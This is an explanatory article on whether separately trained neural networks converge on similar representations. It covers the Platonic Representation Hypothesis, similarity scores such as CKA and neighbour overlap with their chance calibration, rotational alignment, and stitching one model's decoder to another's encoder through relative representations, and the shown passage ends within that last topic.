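# What the transfer of embeddings, steering vectors and adversarial examples between neural networks shows about convergence

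## What does it mean for two neural networks to represent the world alike?

A neural network takes an input such as a photograph or a sentence, turns it into a list of numbers, and transforms that list layer by layer to produce an output, such as a label, a probability for each possible next word, or a reconstructed picture. Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers in each layer, starting from random values. Two networks trained separately start from different random values, and they may also differ in size, design and data. Researchers have nevertheless found many signs that such networks organise their inputs in similar ways. Since 2024 they have argued over whether this is because capable networks all model the same world and therefore converge on one representation.

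The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes for it there. An embedding is a representation that a model outputs, with nearby vectors for inputs of similar meaning. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) illustrates why representations from different models are hard to compare. One image model might encode a fluffy Persian cat as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and another as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Both may classify cats equally well, but we can't tell from the two lists whether the models have organised cats in the same way.

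### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

Suppose a network has two layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix. The first turns the input x into the representation h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The representation becomes Ah, which may look nothing like h, but the output is W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x, the same as before. The second layer undoes the change of basis made in the first, so the change can't be detected from inputs and outputs alone.

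Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that a two-layer linear network can solve a task with almost any hidden representation, unless something besides accuracy constrains the weights. For a small task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solved it perfectly while arranging the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant.

Practical networks allow fewer changes of basis, because they put a nonlinear step between the matrices. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only changes of basis that pass through ReLU intact are those that reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the allowed changes depend on the part of the network.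 *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that one can rotate the vectors passing between a transformer's blocks, adjust the weights to match, and leave every output unchanged. This works because the normalisation step between blocks divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. The proof covers one type of normalisation, and the paper shows how to convert the other common type into it. An arbitrary invertible matrix would not pass through that step intact. However, attention heads, the components that move information between words, allow any invertible change to their value vectors, because the head's output projection can cancel it, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves.

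A network's coordinates depend partly on the random point where training started. Maiorca shows this with five training runs of one autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, on images of handwritten digits. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, which can then be used to plot the points in two dimensions. When Maiorca ran the analysis separately on each of the five networks, the plots were nearly identical, with the same digits clustered in the same arrangement. Applying the first network's directions to the other four produced jumbled plots.

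### What different maps preserve

If coordinates are arbitrary, we can compare two models by looking for the simplest map that carries one model's vectors onto the other's. The simpler that map is, the more the two models have in common.

The strictest candidate is a rotation, which here means any map that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. A looser one is an invertible linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space. A nonlinear map can bend it. Three points in the plane are enough to see the difference between rotating and stretching.

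| | cat | dog | car | cat to dog | cat to car | dog to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Original after a quarter turn | (−1, 1) | (−1, 4) | (−5, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Original with horizontal axis doubled | (2, 1) | (8, 1) | (2, 5) | 6 | 4 | 7.2 |

The quarter turn changes every point's coordinates but none of the distances between points. The two triangles therefore share their geometry, meaning that the distances or angles among the same inputs agree, whatever coordinates each model uses. Doubling one axis destroys that agreement, and the cat's nearest neighbour changes from the dog to the car. But straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and the midpoint between the dog and the car is still the midpoint. Any straight boundary that separated the car from the two animals also has a straight counterpart after the stretch,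 so a later layer that sorts inputs by such boundaries can sort them just as well. A flexible nonlinear map guarantees much less, because it could send the three points to any three places. If such a map turns the first model's vectors into the second's, that shows only that the first model's vectors hold enough information to work out the second's.

Researchers disagree about which of these should count as "the same representation". *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, reports an argument for ignoring all invertible linear differences, since the next layer could undo them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) raises two objections. First, training is sensitive to stretching, so the scale of a direction is not arbitrary. Second, when a layer has at least as many neurons as there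 are inputs in the comparison, a measure that ignores linear differences gives every pair of networks the same score. In the triangle example, a linear map plus a shift can carry any triangle in the plane onto any other, so any two networks that represent three inputs as the corners of a triangle would count as alike.

### How to find the best rotation

Testing whether two models' representations differ by a rotation requires paired data, meaning vectors from both models for the same inputs. Subtracting each model's average vector centres both sets on zero. If the centred vectors are a₁, a₂, … for the first model and b₁, b₂, … for the second, with aᵢ and bᵢ representing the same input, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation R that minimises the total squared distance, the sum of |Raᵢ − bᵢ|².

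Expanding the square gives three terms. Two are the summed squared lengths of the a's and of the b's, which no rotation can change. The third is minus twice the sum of the inner products of bᵢ with Raᵢ, so the best rotation maximizes this sum by making the rotated vectors point along their partners as far as possible. The solution comes from the matrix C, the sum of the products bᵢaᵢᵀ. Its singular value decomposition, C = UΣVᵀ, writes it as a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. The best R keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch, giving R = UVᵀ. The remaining error is the sum of the two squared-length terms minus twice the sum of the stretch factors in Σ.

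This procedure recovers the rotation of the quarter-turned triangle exactly. For the stretched triangle, its best fit turns the original by about ten degrees, which lowers the squared error from 6 to 5.3. An unconstrained linear map would lower the error to zero. We can therefore measure how much of the relation between two models is rotation and how much is stretch by fitting both kinds of map and comparing their errors.

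When a rotation is used to align two networks' vectors, a close fit on the pairs used to find it may mean very little. A rotation can map any set of equally long, mutually perpendicular vectors onto any other such set, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The rotation therefore needs to be tested on pairs that were not used to find it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

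Much of the recent work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different media, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are shadows of the same event, and a good enough model of either photographs or captions becomes a model of the events behind them.

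"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few; larger models are more likely to reach the best available representation; and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also argues mathematically for convergence in an idealised world of discrete events, where each observation identifies exactly one event. If a model is trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random, its ideal embeddings have inner products equal, up to a constant, to log [P(a | b) / P(a)], which measures how much more often a occurs near b than chance would predict. In this world, events occur together equally often whether they are photographed or described in text. An image model and a text model would therefore learn the same inner products, and so the same distances,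 and their representations would differ by at most a rotation.

That is a very strong claim, and the evidence offered for it measures a weaker kind of agreement. Huh and colleagues measured how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in two models, and found that the overlap between language and vision models grows as the language models improve. The overlap reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this score reflects strong alignment with noise or poor alignment with most of the difference unexplained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, while shared neighbours are one of the least demanding forms of agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) limits the convergence to local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*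 (2026) finds that relational structure converges at larger scales too, though the convergence weakens substantially as the test of exact distances gets stricter. Shi and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question.

A separate criticism concerns the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models cannot settle what their representations are about, and suggests more modestly that models may converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. Huh and colleagues also qualify their own claim, noting that a caption cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse, that narrow special-purpose systems may have no reason to converge, and that developers who all aim for human-like systems could make those systems similar through their own choices.

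One of their predictions is that a simple function should translate between two aligned representations, and that it might be possible to find this function without paired data.

### Three claims that come apart

Calling two models alike can mean that their representations share geometry. It can also mean that they agree functionally, giving the same outputs for the same inputs whatever happens inside. Or it can mean that they converged, meaning that they were trained independently and arrived at similar representations because of the task or the world rather than shared parts or data. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for another.

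Functional agreement does not guarantee shared geometry, as the elephant example already suggests. Braun and colleagues also took a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits and reshaped its representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. Matching every output probability constrains the representations more than matching labels does, but only if the match is exact. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each possible output by the inner product of two vectors, one for the input and one for the output, as language models do at their last step. If two such models assign identical probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the whole space, then their final representations differ by an invertible linear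 map, which need not be a rotation.

The guarantee disappears when two models agree almost perfectly rather than exactly. Nielsen and colleagues build two models that both place each input close to the vector for its correct output, but arrange the outputs around the space in a different order. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the average difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. But the two arrangements don't change, and no linear map relates them. Nielsen and colleagues also found marked differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well.

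Conversely, two networks can share a representation at one layer and use it differently afterwards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes language models that represent their inputs similarly but reason differently.

Convergence is harder to establish than either because it is a claim about causes. *Convergence Without Understanding* also compared models before any training. On CKA, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. Similarity that exists before training cannot come from what the models learned about the world. In the linear networks studied by Braun and colleagues, robustness to noise in the weights forced the networks into a geometry fixed by the task, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs did not. So when trained models do share a geometry, part of the reason may be that training tends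 to produce some solutions rather than others that also solve the task.

### Transfer as evidence

Transfer means that something built with one model also works in another. It comes in four main kinds:

- A decoder, the later part of a network that turns representations into outputs, transfers when it works on representations from another network.
- An embedding transfers when a map carries it into a second model's space and it lands near that model's own embedding of the same input.
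- A steering vector, which one adds to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept, transfers when it pushes a second model the same way.
- An adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that one model gets it wrong, transfers when a second model gets it wrong as well.

Adversarial examples stand somewhat apart, because both models receive the altered input directly and nobody has to fit a map between their internal spaces.

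A successful transfer supports a claim to the extent that it would be unlikely if the claim were false, so one result can support some claims better than others. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted a rotation on 1,446 words between Llama-3.1-8B, which handles only text, and Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. They then used it to carry over a vector for "elephant minus dog", two words they had kept out of the fitting. When they added the result to Qwen's processing of a photograph of a dog, the model answered that it saw an elephant. If the two models had arranged these concepts in unrelated ways, a rotation fitted on other words would have sent the vector in a more or less random direction, making that answer very unlikely. The experiment is therefore good evidence of shared geometry, at least for the concepts involved. It is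 much weaker evidence of convergence, because Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could have given its image processing a geometry shaped by language whether or not images alone would have led there. To address this, Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers trained without any text.

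## What do similarity scores measure, and what do they miss?

Most arguments about convergence rely on similarity scores, which are single numbers computed from two models' representations of the same inputs. The debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis mostly uses two of these scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model's representations match those in the other's. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures only how often an input has the same nearest neighbours in both. In 2026, several groups applied these scores to many of the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

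### How the two scores work

Suppose model A represents n inputs as the vectors x₁, …, xₙ, and model B represents the same inputs, in the same order, as y₁, …, yₙ. Suppose also that we have subtracted each model's average vector. The inner product xᵢ·xⱼ is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, so it measures how similar model A makes inputs i and j. Linear CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* introduced as a way to compare networks, is

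CKA = Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)² × Σ (yᵢ·yⱼ)² ]

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The score is 1 when the inner products in one model are a constant multiple of those in the other, and it cannot fall below 0. The two models can have different numbers of features, because the formula uses only inner products.

Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change CKA, because every inner product stays the same. Scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it either, because CKA's numerator and denominator change equally. But CKA does change when the vectors are stretched more in one direction than in another.

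For neighbour overlap, we choose a number k, often 10, and find the k inputs nearest to input i in each model. If these two sets are N_A(i) and N_B(i), then

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. It stays the same under any change of coordinates that preserves each input's nearest neighbours. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve them, but so do many distortions that change CKA, such as moving two well-separated clusters further apart.

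If we give the triangle of cat, dog and car from the previous section a quarter turn, both scores are 1. If we double the horizontal axis, CKA falls to 0.88. The overlap with k = 1 falls to two thirds, because only the cat's nearest neighbour changes.

### Why a near-perfect score can mean little

Suppose model A represents each input by two features, (10a, b), and model B by (10a, c), where a, b and c are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The models share their first feature, but their second features are unrelated.

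CKA can be written as a fraction using the covariances between features, since factors of n cancel. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each feature of A and each feature of B. Each model contributes one factor to the denominator, the square root of the sum of the squared covariances among its own features. The only nonzero covariance between A and B is 100, between the two copies of 10a, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. Within each model, the features have variances of 100 and 1 and no covariance, so each factor is √(100² + 1²) = √10,001. The denominator is therefore 10,001, and CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

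Now suppose model A answers "yes" whenever b is positive, and model B answers "yes" whenever c is positive. The two models agree on half of all inputs, no more often than chance. Their CKA score is still almost perfect because CKA depends on squared variances, so a feature with ten times the spread gets 10,000 times the weight. A rotation fitted between the two models would also leave an error of only about 2 per cent of the total squared length.

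Weighting features by their spread has some justification. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* observes that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, and that distances dominated by those components are useful in practice. But a network may also use directions in which its vectors vary little. According to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), CKA failed an intuitive test of sensitivity to principal components. The paper proposes judging scores by whether they track differences in function, measured by how well simple classifiers perform on representations that differ in, say, depth or random seed. Klabunde and colleagues review several such tests. In one, the distance left after the best rotation tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA did, but no measure was consistently best.

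CKA can also be low for two models that work equally well. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment that took two identical representations and, in one of them, moved the point for a single input far from the rest. CKA fell almost to zero, though the classes were no harder to separate. The moved point's inner product with itself was so large that it dominated the sum used to compute CKA. Davari (2023) concludes in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that one can often change CKA easily without substantially changing what the models do.

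### How high do unrelated models score?

Unrelated representations can have a CKA of 0.5 by chance, so that score doesn't necessarily mean that two models partly agree. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so in both models each input has a large inner product with itself and small ones with everything else. CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity, even though the pattern doesn't show which inputs resemble each other.

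Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance level of CKA, which is its expected value when the inputs of the two models are paired at random. It is √(P_A P_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P_A and P_B are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their vectors spread. For pure noise with 8,192 features and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.89. Real representations concentrate their variation in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it can still rise as models get wider. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width and is about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

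Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model produces 768 scores, any of which could be high by chance, and deeper models produce more.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose a correction called null calibration:

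1. Compute the score s between the two models, taking the maximum over layers if that is what the study reports.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the score again in exactly the same way.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

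A perfect score stays at 1. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how much such a check can matter. Rahbar trained language models on 627 sentences and rewarded them for matching the brain activity of people who had encountered the same sentences. CKA with the brain recordings rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When Rahbar shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the sentences, the same training still reached 0.31.

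Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. They used the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues, 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, and set k to 10. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs lying close together, and found no alignment after calibration. They therefore limit their claim of convergence to which inputs are near each other and exclude the distances between them.

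Calibration removes only the similarity that would arise by chance. If two networks preserve similarities already present in their inputs, shuffling destroys that agreement, so the baseline lacks it and the calibrated score still includes it. The high CKA of the untrained language models in the previous section is a reminder that real agreement need not be learned.

### Agreement weakens at finer scales

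An evaluation set of 1,024 inputs may be too small to test whether two models agree on details, because an image's nearest neighbour in the set may not resemble it much. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared a vision model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLLaMA. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger sets, of up to 15 million captioned images.

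| | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the decline with a picture of a car. In a large set, the picture may have different but sensible neighbours in the two models. The vision model's nearest image may show another car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption describes the same model of car in a different pose.

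Overlap between models of the same medium did not collapse in this way. As the set grew to a million inputs, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of inputs, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35 to 45 per cent. Overlap between vision and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues set k to 1 per cent of the inputs instead of a fixed number. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

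The two-feature example behaves in the same way. With a thousand inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of a point still differ from it noticeably in b or c, and the overlap between the two models is about 0.3 by a rough calculation. With a million inputs, the ten nearest neighbours in model A match the point closely in both a and b, but their values of c are arbitrary, so few of them are also neighbours in model B. The overlap drops to about 0.01. If k is always 1 per cent of the inputs, the overlap stays near 0.3. So when two models share some features but not others, we should expect their overlap to fall as inputs are added and k stays fixed.

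Shi and colleagues argue that part of the collapse occurs because enlarging the set while keeping k fixed makes the test stricter. They measured overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the set reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models by about a third, between different vision models by about 14 per cent, and between copies of one language model trained from different seeds by less than 1 per cent. When k was the same fraction of the set, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4 per cent.

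These findings are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues. Two models with identical geometry would have an overlap of 1 at every scale, so the collapse is evidence against a fully shared representation of images and text. It is still consistent with the coarse agreement that Huh and colleagues measured, because the larger sets test for finer agreement.

Koepke and colleagues also tested where vision and language models stop agreeing, using labelled photographs and captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlated the two rankings. The correlation between vision and language was 0.75 when they kept only each model's three largest principal components, but fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. Different vision models reached at least about 0.82 with each other. The three largest components carried about 80 per cent of the weight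 in CKA, which explains why CKA made vision and language look more alike than the rankings did. Longer captions improved agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely to fully explain the gap between vision and language.

### Agreement on relations and agreement on distances

CKA compares the numerical similarities between all pairs of inputs, while neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are near each other. The two scores therefore differ both in which pairs they cover and in whether the size of the similarities matters. If only one score keeps its trend with model size, either difference could be responsible.

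*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tries to separate them with minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs into one network using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The new score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Like neighbour overlap, it ignores the lengths of the links, but it describes a structure that spans the whole set of inputs.

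On the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, tree overlap exceeded chance for all 204 model pairs after calibration, and it generally rose with model size. The paper then made both scores stricter by giving less credit for a shared link or neighbour when the two models disagreed about its length. When a 1 per cent disagreement in length cut the credit to about 37 per cent, neighbour overlap kept 5.8 per cent of its original value and tree overlap kept 5.5 per cent. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, but their growth with model size also flattened as the rule tightened, which is more informative.

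The evidence that relations converge globally is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of those the trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore largely neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps explain why the two scores had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, overlapped more than chance would predict in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

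They also tested whether vision and language models order distances in the same way and differ only in scale. They first fitted a straight line relating the two models' squared distances, then measured how much of the remaining discrepancy a flexible rising curve could explain. If the models ordered the distances in the same way, the curve should have explained most of it. In the typical pair of models it explained about 0.1 per cent or less, so the models order the distances between inputs differently.

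### Does agreement grow with model size?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts a trend, so imperfect agreement today does not refute it. Researchers dispute whether global agreement rises as models grow. Gröger and colleagues found that this trend disappeared after they calibrated the similarity scores, but Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove it.

The problem arises when a study calibrates the maximum over many layers. The highest real score may come from one pair of layers, but the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, those with the largest effective dimension. If that chance level grows faster than the real score as models get bigger, the calibrated score can fall even while the raw score rises. Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. In their results, a trend of 1 means CKA with vision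 models rises with every increase in model size, and −1 means it falls every time.

| Language model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction in all four families. These calibrations hardly affected neighbour overlap, because its chance level is the same for every layer.

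These trends are fragile, however. Those for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each rest on three models, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on whether unusually large activations are clipped before models are compared, as Huh and colleagues did. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, with chance agreement subtracted, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Neighbour overlap may be robust to calibration, but it is evidently not robust to every reasonable choice. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, because they have shown only that a negative result may be an artefact, not that models converge globally.

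The trend is also less clear among newer models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with a larger set of 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to Huh and colleagues' models predicted the more recent models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued on measures closer to next-word prediction. These comparisons held the vision model fixed, so they don't show what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

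### What a score leaves out

CKA and neighbour overlap both need paired data. If we shuffle the rows of one model's embeddings, the scores fall to chance although neither model has changed. For images and text, somebody must supply captions, so the score depends partly on the pairing. Koepke and colleagues tested this with data in which each caption had up to 12 generated images. Adding images lowered the neighbour overlap between the same vision and language models, because an image's closest neighbours were now often other pictures of the same caption.

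A score also doesn't show whether either model uses the structure being compared. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a test of whether one network can work with another's representations, and found that the two can differ significantly. Raising a score may also bring no practical benefit. The language models that Rahbar trained to match brain recordings showed no detectable improvement on a grammar test. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports a similar result for training that rewards CKA on brain data from different people. CKA rose within training batches, but a measure of agreement on new data fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the weight on the reward went from 0 to 30.

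Finally, a similarity score does not provide a map from one model to the other. CKA starts from the same matrix, C = UΣVᵀ, as the Procrustes method in the previous section. But its numerator is the sum of the squared stretch factors in Σ, and the calculation discards U and V, which are needed to construct the best rotation. Knowing only that two models have a CKA of 0.9 is therefore not enough to work out where a vector from one belongs in the other.

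## What does it show when one model's decoder can read another model's encoder?

We can split a network at any layer into an encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into an output. If two models represent inputs similarly, one model's decoder might work with the other's encoder. Joining them directly usually fails, because the two models use different coordinates. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) reports that attaching the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another produced a hybrid that misclassified more than 99 per cent of images.

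Researchers commonly use one of two methods to make one model's decoder read another model's encoder. They either describe both models' vectors in coordinates that don't depend on the model, or train a small connecting layer between the encoder and decoder. The second method succeeds more easily, so its successes are weaker evidence of shared geometry.

### Locating inputs by their angles to anchors

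Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, took the first approach. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose some reference inputs, called anchors, and compute their vectors a₁, …, aₘ with the first encoder.
2. Replace the vector x of every other input by its cosines with the anchors, r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₘ)). The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.
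3. Train a decoder on these lists of cosines.
4. Run the same anchors, in the same order, through a second encoder, and compute the cosines there.
5. Give the second encoder's cosines to the decoder without any further training.

The list r(x) is the relative representation of the input. It has one number per anchor, so the two encoders can have different widths.

To see which differences between models the method tolerates, suppose a decoder answers "dog" when the cosine with anchor 1 is larger than the cosine with anchor 2, and "car" when it is smaller.

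| | Input | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Cosine with anchor 1 | Cosine with anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After a quarter turn | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Horizontal axis doubled | (6, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.83 | 0.55 |

If the second model's vectors are the first model's rotated by a quarter turn, the cosines stay the same and the decoder still outputs "car". Doubling the horizontal coordinates instead changes the output to "dog". Shifting every vector also changes the cosines. Adding (1, 1) to each vector in the first row gives cosines of 0.91 and 0.98. Moschella and colleagues point out that many networks centre their representations, which reduces this problem.

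The method therefore tests for shared angles. If all the cosines are identical in two models, including those between anchors, and the anchors span both spaces, then a single rotation maps the directions of one model's vectors onto the other's. The vectors' lengths can still differ, because cosines don't depend on length. But a decoder can work even if the cosines don't match exactly, as long as the errors don't push inputs across its decision boundaries.

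### Stitching without training

Moschella and colleagues first compared two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared words with 300 random anchors. A word's two relative representations had an average cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the original vectors. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word, but the ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 34 to 39 per cent.

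They then joined encoders to decoders from autoencoders trained with different random seeds on four image datasets. With ordinary representations, the average reconstruction error rose from 1.6 with an encoder's own decoder to 101 with another run's decoder. With relative representations, it rose from 2.8 to 8.2. However, the autoencoders with relative representations used the cosines during training, which may have made their angles more compatible.

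The tests with pretrained encoders tell us more about models that nobody built to be compatible. In one, Moschella and colleagues trained a decoder with an English language model to tell good product reviews from bad ones, then connected it to models trained separately on Spanish, French and Japanese. The anchors were either reviews translated from English or matching sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

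| Encoder's language | Ordinary vectors | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Guessing would score about 50, so the decoder clearly obtains usable information from all three foreign models, though much less from the Japanese one.

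Scores fell further when the task required finer distinctions. Moschella and colleagues trained decoders on a vision transformer, ViT-base, and gave them the relative representations of other image models. With 20 broad classes, the score fell from 91.9 with ViT-base's own encoder to 84.3 with ViT-small and 76.8 with RexNet, a convolutional network. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, it fell from 78.9 to 48.3 with ViT-small and 30.8 with RexNet. So these models share enough angular structure for a decoder to sort images into broad groups, but much less of the structure that separates similar classes.

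### Distortions that cosines do not absorb

Part of the loss could come from stretches and shifts, which change cosines even when two models arrange their inputs in the same way up to a linear map. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replaced the cosine with

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the model's average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of its vectors. Subtracting μ removes any shift, and Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction according to how much the vectors vary along it. If a second model's vectors are Ax + c for some invertible matrix A, its mean is Aμ + c and its covariance is AΣAᵀ. The matrix A then cancels:

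(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

In the example above, suppose the first model's vectors have mean zero and variance 1 along both axes, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The whitened inner products of the input with the two anchors are 3 and 4. After the horizontal axis doubles, its variance is 4, and the products are 6 × 2/4 = 3 and 4 × 1/1 = 4, the same as before. Svendsen and colleagues slightly smooth the covariance to keep the calculation stable, so the cancellation is only approximate.

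They also replaced the single-input anchors with weighted averages of many inputs, using the same weights in every model. They optimised the weights so that the anchors cover the space without duplicating one another. Averaging also reduces the effect of any one input that two models place differently.

The table shows some results with 300 anchors. The last column is for anchors learned without any reward for agreement between models.

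| Encoder | Decoder trained on | Encoder with its own ordinary decoder | Random anchors and cosines | Learned anchors and whitened products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | RexNet | 93.2 | 77.7 | 90.8 |
| RexNet | ViT-small | 81.6 | 56.7 | 76.9 |
| French language model | English language model | 93.8 | 68.6 | 90.7 |

Rewarding agreement among the training encoders, without ever using the encoder under test, added another one or two points. Svendsen and colleagues also tested, on sentences generated from templates, whether a sentence's relative representation in one language model was closest to that of the same sentence in another. The success rate for matching GPT-2 to TinyLlama rose from 1.7 to 95.7 per cent.

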